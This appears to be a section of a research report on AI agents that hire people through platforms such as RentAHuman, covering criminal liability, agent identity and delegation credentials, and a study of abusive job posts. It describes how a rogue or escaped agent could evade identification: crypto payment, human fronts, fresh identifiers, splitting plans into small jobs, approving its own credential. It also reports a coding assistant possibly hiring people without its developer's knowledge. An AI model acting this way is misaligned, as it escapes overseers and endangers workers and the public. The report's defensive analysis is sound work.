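| Mechanical Turk and Prolific | Yes | Mainly account and payment details | Not routinely | No |

On labour platforms, the checks fall mainly on workers because clients want to know whom they are letting into their homes, tax offices want to know who earned the money, and platforms have little reason to put obstacles in front of paying customers. The same bias can appear on sites built for AI hirers. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* describes how its writer, a lawyer licensed in Iran, tried to register on RentAHuman and learned that the site's bounties weren't available in that country.

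Finance is an exception, because banks identify both the person paying and the person receiving. If a hirer's identity is on record anywhere, it is most likely at the bank or card company. Payment is therefore the most useful step for an investigator, and the step where a rogue agent has most reason to evade identification, for instance by paying in crypto or by having a human front pay.

### Who is liable when an agent hires people

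A name helps the police partly because they can question or charge the person it belongs to. Krook examines, mainly under English law, whom a prosecutor could charge if an agent hired people and a crime resulted. He considers five situations: an agent that turns to crime on its own, a user who orders a crime, a user whom nobody can identify, a group of users, and a chain of agents that instruct one another. For each, he considers the user, the agent, the developer and the hired worker, giving 20 outcomes.

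The party in question is clearly liable in only one of the 20 cases, where a user deliberately sets an agent to commit a crime. Ten cases depend on what somebody knew, intended or neglected to do. In the other nine, the party isn't liable.

Five of the nine are the AI agent itself, which has no legal personality and so can't be guilty of anything, even when a person is convicted. The nine are therefore not nine unpunished crimes. Three more are the user and developer of the agent that turned to crime by itself, and the user nobody can identify. The ninth is apparently the developer in the chain of agents, whose liability Krook rates as very unlikely. The more telling figure is that four of the five situations could end with nobody liable, because only the case of the criminal user always has a guilty person.

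In those four, criminal responsibility may depend entirely on the worker. English law doesn't punish an innocent agent, someone who is unknowingly used by another person to commit a crime. Krook's example is the old case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died, and the court convicted Saunders of murdering the child. The law holds the person who planned the act responsible instead of the person who did it. If an AI agent did the planning, there may be no guilty person.

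Workers are liable if they knew the essential facts of the crime, and perhaps if they suspected the truth and chose not to ask. An agent can keep workers from knowing or suspecting this by splitting up the plan, as in the bank robbery example. JURIST's commentary describes a hypothetical stalker's agent that does the same, using separate workers to note when a person leaves a building, photograph an address and record which car is outside a house.

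Two points in Krook's account of English law look out of date. He writes that a user who orders one crime is also liable for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the Supreme Court held that foresight is only evidence of intention and isn't enough on its own, so such users may escape liability more often than he suggests. He also says that helpers are generally immune if the user abandons the plan. But under the Serious Crime Act 2007, assisting or encouraging a crime can be an offence even if the crime never takes place, provided the helper intends or believes that it will. A worker who knowingly helped prepare a robbery could therefore be liable even if the robbery never happened. Neither point affects workers who didn't know they were helping with a crime.

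Developers are also hard to hold criminally liable, because they seldom intend or foresee the particular crime and English courts are reluctant to punish a failure to act. Krook thinks a developer who knew of a danger and put in no safeguards might be guilty of criminal negligence. A developer who had put in safeguards could blame a user who got around them.

Civil law has a similar gap. JURIST's commentary points out that when a worker accepts a job posted by an agent, the worker's contract could be with the developer, the account holder or the platform. A worker who doesn't get paid may not know whom to sue.

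### When nobody can find the user

Users can hide behind a VPN, a shell company or several accounts, or run a model with published weights that needs no account. Krook's analysis shows that when the user can't be found, prosecutors lose a defendant and may also struggle to hold the developer liable. Without the user there are probably no chat logs, so investigators can't tell whether the agent was following the user's instructions or acting on its own. The developer's liability may depend on this, because a prosecutor who wants to show that the safeguards failed has to rule out that the user deliberately broke them.

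The worker is then the only person anyone can identify, and Krook thinks the police could feel strong pressure to hold the worker responsible. The platforms' identity checks make this more likely, because the platforms have the worker's passport details and perhaps only a card number for the client. The worker may also have the best surviving evidence. If the agent wrote that it had decided to do something other than what its user wanted, that message might be the only proof of what happened.

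A verified client would turn this into one of Krook's other situations. Investigators would have somebody who could produce the logs, but they might not get a conviction, because the client could be an innocent user with a misaligned agent.

### Krook's proposals

Krook compares his proposal of strict liability for users with the Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal is liable for the harm it does after escaping, even if the keeper was not careless. A user who released an agent of a kind known to be dangerous would be liable in the same way. He concedes that an agent may have shown no sign of danger before, and that his proposed offence of getting round an AI system's safeguards could cover researchers who do so for good reasons.

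He proposes strict liability for developers whose systems cause society-wide harm, as already applies to some chemical pollution. He would also borrow from Australian law the idea that a court can infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, so that a prosecutor need not find one guilty executive. He expects workers to have a duty to take reasonable care, for example by enquiring before they accept a huge transfer of money from an agent.

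He rejects punishing agents, because a punished agent could start again as a new copy with a new identifier, and banning the whole model would penalise everyone else who uses it. He has more sympathy for schemes that tie everything an agent does to an identified person. *How to Count AIs*, for example, proposes grouping a user's agents into a kind of corporation that courts could fine. He thinks such a scheme would still leave gaps.

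The proposals for users, including strict liability, work only if somebody can find the user. Where nobody can, only the proposals for developers and workers have any effect. A duty of care on workers might create demand for client verification, because workers who risked prosecution would have a reason to turn down clients the platform hadn't checked. But it would also put the greatest legal risk on someone earning ten dollars for a photograph, who usually can't check the client.

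## Technical designs for identifying AI agents and their owners

A worker offered ten dollars for a photograph usually can't check who wants it, and the labour platform may have only the client's card number. Several research groups have designed ways for an AI agent to carry proof of who is responsible for it, which a platform's software could check before posting a job. Nearly all these designs use digital signatures. The signer keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can then use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since.

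A delegation credential is a signed statement that a named person or organisation authorised an agent to do certain things. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) shows how to issue one with the login technology that websites already use. When somebody signs in to an online shop with a Google account, Google acts as an identity provider, meaning it vouches for the user to the shop. In the paper's scheme, the identity provider would also help vouch for the user's agent.

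### One roof photograph with a signed credential

Suppose an insurer wants its agent to hire someone to photograph a storm-damaged roof. A claims manager logs in to the identity provider, which issues an ID token, a short signed file about her. She then registers the agent, which gets its own file listing its identifier and perhaps its underlying model and known limitations. Finally, she signs a third file, the delegation token, which authorises the agent to act for her. It contains a digital fingerprint of each of the other two files, so nobody can attach it to a different person or agent.

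The manager can also set limits in the delegation token. She might allow the agent to post photography jobs until Friday on one named platform, only at addresses with open claims, for up to $20 a job and $200 in total. The token can include a web address where a platform can check whether she has withdrawn it.

The agent sends the job to the platform with the three files. The platform's software checks the signatures, the expiry date and the withdrawal list, and compares the job with the limits. It should also make the agent sign a random number with the agent's own private key, because otherwise anyone who had copied the files could use them. If every check passes, the platform posts the job and stores the files with the job number. An investigator who starts from the photograph can then trace it to the claims manager without matching a bank's records with a model company's.

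The job page might show the worker that an AI agent posted the job for this insurer, and which provider verified the insurer's name. The insurer may prefer not to give its name to every photographer. South and colleagues describe a variant, using a standard called Verifiable Credentials, that would let it reveal only a chosen fact, such as that it is a licensed business.

Suppose the agent malfunctions on Wednesday and starts ordering pictures of every house in the street. The platform refuses those jobs because the addresses aren't on the list. The manager hears about it and withdraws the token, so the agent can't post anything else under it. But if the platform checks the withdrawal list only when a job is posted, a worker who has already accepted a job will still take the picture.

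*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposal for a similar credential, includes a sample file for an email assistant. The file expires after 24 hours and lists the model, the company that provides it, the purpose of the delegation and permissions such as reading and drafting email. It identifies the user only by an account number. A labour platform that received such a file would have to ask the identity provider for the user's name, and the identity provider might not know it either.

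The weakest part of the design is the identity check behind the credential. South and colleagues would allow a credential to rest on only an email account, as logins to ordinary apps do. A rogue agent that opened an email account could then issue itself a technically valid credential. *Know Your Agent*, an article by Didit, a company that sells identity checks, points out that cryptography can prove that someone delegated authority but can't prove that this person exists. The company has an interest in saying so, but it is right, because a credential is only as reliable as the identity check done at the start.

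### Who sets the limits

South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks from limits on resources. Ordinary software can enforce a list of addresses or a spending cap, but it can't reliably decide whether a job is a "harmless errand". They therefore recommend that users write their wishes in plain language, that a language model turn these into strict rules about resources, and that users check the rules before they take effect. They concede that the model may mistranslate, that an attacker may trick it into granting too much, and that people who get many approval requests stop reading them.

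Such limits protect the insurer from its own agent. They do much less to protect the public from the agent's owner, since a burglar can sign a credential with generous limits for an agent that photographs security cameras. They also fail if the agent can sign for itself. If the owner has left it a logged-in browser, the agent might be able to open the identity provider's page and approve its own request. Keeping the signing key on a separate phone that asks for a fingerprint would prevent this, as long as the owner reads each request before approving it.

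The caps in a credential don't make a rogue agent pass more identity checks either. A verified owner can sign another credential in seconds, so an agent that controls the owner's account can get another $200 whenever it runs out. A platform would have to count jobs per owner for the cap to be effective.

### Identifying the agent itself

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes IDs for AI agents, with the owner's name optional. Each ID belongs to an instance, roughly one user's chat session with a system such as ChatGPT. It contains a unique string and can link to information such as the developer's documentation of the system, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances it created or that created it. A photographer considering a job from an agent, or software acting for the photographer, could see that earlier workers had complained about the same agent.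 Chan and colleagues think that attaching a user's identity may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings.

They consider three ways to cheat such a system. An attacker could try to change the ID on its way to the platform, but ordinary web encryption prevents this. An attacker could invent an ID and claim that OpenAI issued it, but the ID would lack OpenAI's signature. Or an attacker could attach a genuine ID to a different agent. This is harder to prevent and requires the issuer to tie the ID to the particular messages that the agent sends. Even if these defenses work, the platform still has to trust the issuer, and the information linked to the ID may be out of date. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it.

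The links between instances matter most for a plan split into small jobs. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user's agent creates several sub-agents at different AI companies, and each makes scam phone calls. The telephone company records every sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The paper adds that the police could probably find the user without IDs, by tracing internet addresses, so IDs would mainly save time. An agent that used a separate sub-agent for each of the four jobs in Krook's bank robbery example would leave the same kind of trail. But a user could break the link by copying the text of one session into a new one by hand.

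Today there is usually no chain of delegation to follow. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an agent can now create further agents without registering them or recording the authority under which each one acts. Ordinary login technology handles this poorly, according to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents. OAuth, the standard that lets one app use another on a person's behalf, was designed for a person who is present to consent and a single step from one app to one service. An agent may act hours later and go through several services in a row. Developers therefore tend to let it reuse its user's login or give it a key with broad access, so no one can tell from the records whether the person or the agent acted. The review found no widely deployed credential format that carries a checkable chain of delegation from one agent to the next.

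*IDs for AI Systems* lists crowdwork platforms among the places where ID requirements make most sense, because an AI system that can contact people and persuade them to act could have a much larger effect on the world. But it proposes that agents without an ID should still get access, perhaps at a slower rate. If a platform let unidentified clients post one job a day, a rogue agent could still hire someone to take a photograph that day, but a plan that needed 100 jobs would take over three months unless the agent opened more accounts. The restriction also has to apply to clients who appear to be human, since an agent could otherwise avoid it by posing as one.

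### Proving that a person stands behind an agent

A personhood credential proves that its holder is a real and distinct person without revealing which one. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) requires that an issuer, such as a tax office, give each person at most one credential, and that nobody, including the issuer, be able to use it to track the person across websites.

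To get a credential, a person goes through a partly offline check, such as appearing in person or presenting a passport. The person's phone can then produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The website learns only that a valid credential exists and receives a pseudonym that works on that site alone. The site can tell if the same person tries to sign up again. Two sites can't match their pseudonyms, even if they and the issuer pool their records.

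Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use these credentials to vouch for their agents. In their example, an anonymous marketplace lets AI assistants post listings if a real person has vouched for them. If an assistant causes harm and its owner does nothing about it, the site suspends the owner, who can't simply open another account. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the credential alone doesn't provide the owner's name, which someone would need in order to sue.

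Against rogue agents, personhood credentials are good for counting clients but poor for tracing them. A platform can tell when two of its jobs come from the same client, but the design prevents two platforms from finding out that they share a client. In the scheme from South and colleagues, an identity provider that handles every login could connect jobs across platforms, which they count among the scheme's privacy risks.

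The limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single institution has too much power, and each person could then hold several credentials. If there were three issuers, a rogue agent could get 100 accounts with the help of 34 people.

Adler and colleagues are confident that AI systems can't obtain these credentials because they assume that AI systems can't pass for a person offline or break modern cryptography. Even if both assumptions hold, an AI system could pay someone to enrol. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a site lets one credential unlock any number of accounts, much as bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out. They propose limiting the number of accounts per credential and requiring regular renewal, so that a sold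 credential soon expires.

Few people had a similar credential when the paper appeared. Worldcoin, the largest system of this kind, had announced six million sign-ups by July 2024, and another, Proof of Humanity, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022. A labour platform that required such a credential then would have turned away nearly all its customers.

### What was in use in 2026

The industry has moved fastest on shopping, because online shops want to tell a customer's agent from a bot that scrapes prices or tests stolen cards. An agent can easily give a false name in a web request, so several companies have adopted signatures. Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, a company that operates agents publishes its public keys on its website and signs each request its agents send. The receiving site looks up the key and checks the signature. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in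 a similar way in 2025, and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of websites, supports the method.

A valid signature of this kind proves which company's software sent a request. It doesn't identify the user, but a labour platform would know which company to ask, and that company may have the user's ID. If somebody runs an agent at home, there is no such company to ask.

Card networks have built schemes on the same idea. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, lets a shop check that a request comes from an agent in Visa's programme. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a substitute card number that works only for that agent and within the limits the cardholder set. The bank that issued the card normally has the cardholder's verified name, which would be a better basis for identifying an agent's owner than an email account.

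Payment standards for agents differ widely in how much they reveal about the payer. Cahill, a law firm, names three that were spreading quickly in 2026: x402, the Agent Payments Protocol and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, a user signs a "mandate" that either approves a particular purchase or sets terms for the agent's later purchases. Anyone checking a payment can see that the user approved it. With x402, which the crypto exchange Coinbase developed, a website answers a request with a price and the agent's software sends digital dollars from a wallet. The site doesn't require an account or a name. A platform that accepted x402 payments without any other check would be close to ideal for commissioning work anonymously.

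| Design | What a valid check proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | Which running copy of an AI system acted | The owner, unless the issuer recorded one |
| Delegation credential | That an account holder authorised the agent within set limits | Whether the account holder's name is real |
| Personhood credential | That some real person vouches for the agent | Which person |
| Signed web request | Which company's software sent the request | Which user it acted for |
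| Signed payment mandate | That a user approved a payment or its terms | What the purchase is for |
| x402 payment | That somebody controls a wallet with money in it | Everything about that somebody |

These standards were written for purchases, and a job posting is an unusual purchase because the worker may enter somebody's building. Still, a labour platform could adopt them without much work. The operators of a site such as RentAHuman already know whether a post came in by a software route, so they could require a credential on those routes. Chan and colleagues note that such a rule is easier for services that expect only agents than for those that also serve other kinds of client.

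General standards for delegation were further behind. *AI Identity* described a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, as still at an early stage in 2026. Didit lists three other IETF drafts that take different approaches. In one, each agent that passes work to another gives it narrower permissions and an earlier expiry date, and the service that receives the final request checks every step in the chain. If the insurer's agent used a helper to post the job, the helper could spend no more than the insurer had allowed the first agent.

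### "Know your agent"

Financial firms have begun to discuss "know your agent" checks, by analogy with know-your-customer rules. According to Didit, senior officials at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, told *The Banker* magazine in June 2026 that banks should start preparing for them. These remarks aren't binding, and they concerned banks rather than labour platforms.

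Nejc Korosec, head of compliance at the payments firm Moneyhub, reports that Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, confirmed in January 2026 that the rules on senior managers' accountability still apply when AI makes the decisions. The financial firm that deploys the system is therefore responsible for the outcome. This helps if a bank's own agent misbehaves, but it isn't clear who is responsible when a customer's agent does. Korosec thinks existing rules give no clear answer when two agents agree on something that breaks those rules.

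His own proposal is for a financial institution to issue each agent a credential that covers particular types of transaction and that the customer can cancel. The AI model may negotiate freely, but separate conventional software moves the money and rejects anything over the customer's limit. A human officer approves large or unfamiliar transactions. The part useful for hiring is that the credential comes from a bank that has already checked its customer.

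American Banker's *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* argues that existing US anti-money-laundering and sanctions rules might already require banks to link every agent to a verified customer. This is a commentator's reading of the rules, and such a requirement, too, would cover hirers only when they pay through a bank.

### Stolen, lent and missing credentials

None of these designs can detect an owner's intentions. A burglar's credential would be as valid as the insurer's, although having to give a name might deter some burglars.

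Someone other than the owner can also use a genuine credential. A thief who has both the file and the private key will pass every check until the owner notices and cancels the credential, so short expiry times help. If the owner lent it willingly, nobody will cancel it. *IDs for AI Systems* compares this to an adult buying alcohol for a minor, where the seller checks a real ID and the adult hands over the drink later. The paper suggests that people may hesitate to lend an ID if the borrower could ruin its reputation. But a human front who has never hired anyone has no reputation to lose.

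Stolen credentials also put their owners at risk. Chan, Kolt and colleagues warn that investigators who rely too heavily on IDs could accuse innocent people who have no way to show that the system failed. They therefore advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence. An investigator who finds the insurer's name on a suspicious job would still have to establish whether the insurer posted it.

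When credentials are voluntary, a rogue agent can decline to show one. Adler and colleagues borrow an answer from economics. If honest owners can easily prove that they stand behind their agents, most will do so, and people will start to distrust agents without that proof. How much this helps depends on how many honest owners take part. Suppose 10,000 agents use a platform and ten of them are rogue. If a tenth of the honest agents carry credentials, about one in 900 of the agents without them is rogue, and a moderator learns almost nothing from a missing credential. If 99% of the honest agents carry them, about one in 11 of the rest is rogue, and the platform could review every remaining agent by hand.

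The calculation no longer holds if human clients need no credential. If the platform also has 90,000 of them, an agent that uses an ordinary browser is one suspect among some 90,000. The platform would have to ask human clients for proof too, either of their names or at least of their personhood.

### Coming back under a new identifier

Krook objected to punishing agents because a punished agent could return as a new copy with a new identifier. He is right if the identifier belongs only to the agent. Under the scheme in *IDs for AI Systems*, anyone who clicks "new chat" creates a new instance with a new ID. Websites where agents offer their services have the same weakness. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025, since updated) describes several that appeared in early 2026, such as ClawGig, and finds that new agents can enter cheaply and with limited verification.

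*Tempting the Agent* (2026) treats this as an economic problem. An agent that has built up a good reputation can take the money that customers have entrusted to it, abandon its identity and start again under another. Put simply, this pays when

$$G > R + C$$

where G is what the agent gains by cheating, R is the future business that its reputation would have brought, and C is the cost of coming back. In human markets, misconduct can lead to lawsuits and exclusion, which keep C fairly high even when identification is imperfect.

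A rogue agent that wants errands done has little use for future business, so R is close to zero and nearly everything depends on C. If a platform bans only the agent's identifier, C is close to zero too. Platforms can answer Krook by banning the verified owner. The agent then needs another verified owner each time it returns, whether through a stolen identity, a forged passport or a human front, and each attempt could expose it.

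In the model of repeated checks, if a platform bans only agents' identifiers, one verified owner is enough for the whole plan. Banning owners works like a cap on tasks per identity, except that the cap depends on how quickly the platform notices misconduct. If it notices after five tasks instead of 20, an agent that needs 100 tasks has to find 20 owners instead of five, and its chance of success falls from 91% to 67%. Banning owners therefore works only where platforms catch misconduct quickly, and a platform has no reason to ban a client who orders and pays for a picture of a building.

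A ban also has to follow the owner to other platforms. Otherwise an owner banned from one site can move to another, as happens with today's login keys. Platforms that knew owners' names could share lists of banned owners, but personhood credentials would prevent platforms from matching their lists.

If an innocent user's agent has gone rogue, a ban mainly serves to warn that user. *How to Count AIs* distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human, from "thick" identity, which tells one agent from another. A user with ten agents needs both, because thin identity allows a complaint to reach the user and thick identity shows which agent to stop.

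Neither kind helps in this way against an agent that has escaped its owner and runs on its own machines, because there is no human a truthful credential could name. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that people who run their own agents could get IDs from an automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates. This would suit honest hobbyists, but an escaped agent could also use the service, as often as it liked, unless the service first required a verified owner. If it did, the agent would have to find a person to act as its front. A banned front would lose an account and perhaps get a visit from the police, while the agent would lose only the time and money needed to recruit another.

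## What has been observed on marketplaces where AI agents hire people

An AI agent that has lost a person acting as its front could look for another on a marketplace built for AI hirers. The best-documented of these is RentAHuman, which opened in early February 2026 and left out most of the steps where labour platforms normally question a client. The evidence on it comes from one detailed study, a later count of listings, reporters' accounts and the platform's own documents.

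### How RentAHuman works

Alexander Liteplo, an engineer at the crypto project UMA Protocol, built the site with AI-written code. According to tportal's *Web stranica na kojoj AI agenti zapošljavaju ljude?*, he had several agents based on Claude repeat a task until the code was finished. Workers list their skills, location and price. A client can message them or post a "bounty", a paid task that workers apply for.

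Liteplo reported 10,000 RentAHuman users within 48 hours, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, and the platform claimed 539,000 registered workers after two weeks. Growth has since nearly stopped. JURIST's commentary in July gave 776,000 sign-ups, and RentAHuman advertised 787,000 profiles on 3 December. These are all the platform's own figures. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reports that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles when the platform claimed more than 70,000 workers.

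The platform publishes software that connects an agent to the site through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, a May 2026 copy of the instructions, describes two ways to sign up. An agent can generate a short code that a human operator enters on the site to link the agent to their account. Or it can register itself with a name and an email address and immediately get a working key without a human operator, which is the option a rogue agent would choose.

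Each agent also gets a pair of cryptographic keys and an identifier derived from the public one, so another agent can't impersonate it. The keys prove only that the same software has come back. The agent can create, switch and delete identities whenever it likes, so it can easily return under a new one. An account needs some verification before it can create extra API keys, but confirming an email address may be enough.

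Payment is the step most likely to identify an agent's operator. When an agent with a standard account rents a particular person, it receives a link to a checkout page run by the payment company Stripe, where the operator pays into escrow. If the operator uses a card, a bank knows whose it is. Enterprise accounts pay after the work is done. But API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, a directory entry from July 2026, also lists payment in USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, which could come from a private wallet.

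According to API Evangelist, posters can set or remove a cap on their spending by sending a request to the platform's software. The cap protects a company from an agent that overspends by mistake, but an agent whose key allowed it to change the settings could remove the cap.

In February, workers on RentAHuman could earn identity badges, but they had no comparable way to tell who a client was. By December the site had shifted towards ordinary customers, offering sign campaigns, design comparisons and user testing. It still advised clients to check a worker's verification before choosing, and advertised no verification of clients. Only a partner operator called Figure can run the platform's ongoing data-collection programmes, and agents can't post them through MCP. The platform can therefore reserve a type of work for an approved client.

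### What the 303 posts asked for

Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded every post on the site's public list on the afternoon of 20 February 2026. The oldest of the 303 posts dated from 5 February, the week the site opened. Of these posts, 204 had come through the website, 52 from software using an API key and 47 through MCP. The 99 programmatic posts (API and MCP), 32.7% of the total, came from only 28 accounts, and the five busiest accounts posted 49 of them.

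Two coders separately read all the posts, decided whether each was relevant to security, and then sorted the relevant ones into six classes of abuse. They discussed any disagreements, and if they still disagreed, they counted the post as harmless.

| Class of abuse | Posts | Median price per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Create new email and phone accounts, with places for up to 100 workers |
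| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | Pose as somebody else in job interviews and daily meetings |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phone a public library and confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account, with places for up to 500 workers |
| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Assist with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Sign up to a crypto exchange through the poster's link |

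The median price across all the posts was $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars. Mehta and Deshkumar's abstract gives $25 as the price of the abusive tasks, but that figure covers all the posts. Four of the six classes of abusive tasks were cheaper. Only 13 of the 303 posts quoted a price in cryptocurrency.

One of the account-fraud posts comes close to advertising for human fronts. It offered $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account on a financial platform, and 35 people applied, though the data doesn't show whether any of them handed over an account. The referral posts paid $3 to $5 to people who opened a crypto exchange account and passed its KYC check. Those workers may have kept their accounts, since the poster may have wanted only the sign-up bonus.

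The reconnaissance class comes closest to what a rogue agent might want done in the physical world. Seven of its 12 posts came from GroundAssist, an automated system that paid people to phone an institution and report back. Another client asked for a cold soft drink to be delivered to a man at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. But one post asked workers to find a named individual in San Francisco and approach them in person, and it required skill in investigating people through public sources. That post looks dangerous from its text alone, while the others could be harmless or part of something worse, as with the photograph of a building.

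Only 14 posts required the worker to be at a particular place. Mehta and Deshkumar put this at 8.3%, which matches the share of the 168 posts still open. The share of all 303 posts would be under 5%.

### How reliable the labels and rules are

Several of the study's figures don't fit together. To show that the two coders agreed, Mehta and Deshkumar report a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

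$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of posts on which the coders agreed and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. The study reports a kappa of 0.86 for the first decision and disagreement on 24 of the 303 posts, so $p_o$ is about 0.92. With a yes-or-no label and agreement that high, $p_e$ can't be noticeably below one half, so kappa can't exceed about 0.84. If each coder marked about one post in six as relevant, as the final count of 51 suggests, $p_e$ and kappa are both about 0.72. That is still fairly good agreement, but weaker than the study reports.

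The seven text rules flagged 51 posts that the study counts as abusive, but its six classes contain only 35, so at least 16 belong to none of them. The rule against posts that offer many places at a low price may have flagged many of these, since it flagged 34 of the 51. That rule would flag a post from a fraudster who wants fake followers, but also one from a company paying a hundred people two dollars each to try an app.

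The single false positive is also weaker evidence of the rules' accuracy than it seems. When the rules flagged two posts that one coder had considered borderline, Mehta and Deshkumar reexamined the posts and counted them as abusive. The rules therefore influenced the labels they were tested against, although Mehta and Deshkumar say that writing the rules last prevented circularity. They also didn't count obvious test posts and spam as false positives.

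None of the rules checks for reconnaissance, although it is the largest class of abusive posts. According to the study, every abusive post matched at least one rule, so the reconnaissance posts must have matched for some other reason, perhaps because they gave a contact address outside the platform.

Mehta and Deshkumar conclude that the site had almost no moderation. Posts asking for 100 new accounts with shared passwords stayed up, which is good evidence that the site missed some obvious cases. But the public list leaves out posts that the platform has hidden or deleted, so the study couldn't have found any that moderators removed.

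### Automated posts and autonomous agents

Posts from programmatic channels don't necessarily come from AI agents acting on their own. If a person wrote a short script to post 20 jobs from a spreadsheet, the platform would record all 20 as coming from software. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Is RentAHuman the Future of Labor?* nevertheless took the study's figure to mean that AI agents seemed to be starting about a third of the jobs.

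Mehta and Deshkumar looked for three signs of automation. The median gap between programmatic posts was under four minutes, compared with about 34 minutes for posts made through the website, and one account posted 20 jobs with a typical gap of 28 seconds. Many titles were nearly identical. Some posts also told workers to send results to a web address, where a program could collect them.

An ordinary script written by a person could also produce all three, so they are evidence of automation but not of autonomy. The web addresses even suggest that nobody was checking the posts. Some pointed to 127.0.0.1, which on any computer means that same computer, so a worker who followed the instruction would have sent the result to their own machine, not to the poster. This looks more like a developer's test setting that someone forgot to change than the sign of a closed automated loop that Mehta and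 Deshkumar take it to be.

The job descriptions don't show whether agents acted on their own initiative either. An account called Bubo Dangerson offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with exact positions for the screws and cameras, and explained, "I need a body." An AI agent may have written that on its own initiative, or its owner may have asked for it as a joke. Another account, called Cursor Agent, posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a code editor. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that a coding assistant may have been hiring people without its developer's knowledge. That would be the closest case in the data to an agent exceeding its authority, but the developer could also have told it to get help.

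The site's labels are no better evidence. The study reports that every programmatic post carried the label "human", but it also describes an account, OmegaAI Bot, that posted by API key and carried the label "other".

Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, reported a newer count in October by Iman YeckehZaare, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT. Of 779 listings, 676 were labelled "human", 72 were labelled as an agent or bot, and 31 were labelled "other". YeckehZaare warned that the user or the platform sets the label and that nobody can verify it from public data. The share labelled as an agent or bot had risen from almost nothing to about 9%, but the rise could come from more honest labelling as easily as from more agents.

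Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. He also said that the platform can tell humans and agents apart because users identify themselves, but this doesn't work if a user lies.

People were behind some of the jobs that drew attention to the site. In October a worker was paid $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." The client was Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist and doctoral student who wanted to try the platform. In February an account called Symbient, which presented itself as an AI, paid $100 for someone to hold a sign saying that an AI had paid them. It is unknown whether a person came up with that job too. Researchers who count such jobs as AI systems recruiting humans may therefore be including some that people set up for the novelty.

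### Companies whose agents hire openly

According to JURIST, agents on RentAHuman usually work for a company or developer. These companies may have no reason to hide, and some use the jobs as advertising. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* summarises the experience of WIRED reporter Reece Rogers, who offered himself for hire on the site. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic's office for an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him.

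A human recruiter who behaved like that would waste a lot of time, but sending the messages took the agent almost no effort. So the effort of persuading people one at a time, which normally limits a recruiter, may hardly limit an agent. The messages didn't persuade Rogers, though, who found them unpleasant.

Software companies now build this kind of hiring into their own products. Sazabi's *RentAHuman*, a help page from September 2026, explains how to connect the company's AI agent to the marketplace with one API key. The agent can then search for workers, post jobs, put money in escrow and release it. The customer can turn off the payment functions or give the agent read-only access. Because the customer has a Sazabi account, Sazabi can identify them, even though a worker might see only a display name.

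Some firms have arranged human help for an agent without a marketplace. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model could ask Andon Labs staff to do physical work, such as restocking, for an hourly fee. The staff knew that an AI was instructing them and which company was responsible, so they could question an odd request or have someone stop the agent. At one point the model malfunctioned and announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

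These cases show that an AI agent can be a client without anyone hiring anonymously. The agent's operator could easily pass client verification in each one. But the cases are poor evidence about rogue agents, because the companies that publicise their agents' hiring are those with no reason to hide it.

### How little of the work got done

RentAHuman made it very easy to offer work, but few people did paid work through it in its first weeks. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 295 of the 303 posts, or 97.4%, had filled all or some of their places. This can't be right, because 168 posts were still open and clients had cancelled another 50. Only the other 85 posts, or 28%, had a worker assigned, had some places filled or were closed as completed.

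The 295 seems to count places, not posts, since the study also reports that 194 of them came from just nine posts. A post can offer up to 500 places, and the 303 posts offered 12,049 in all, so about 2.4% of the places were filled, though another part of the study gives 0.8%. Even at the higher figure, there were about 100 applications for every filled place.

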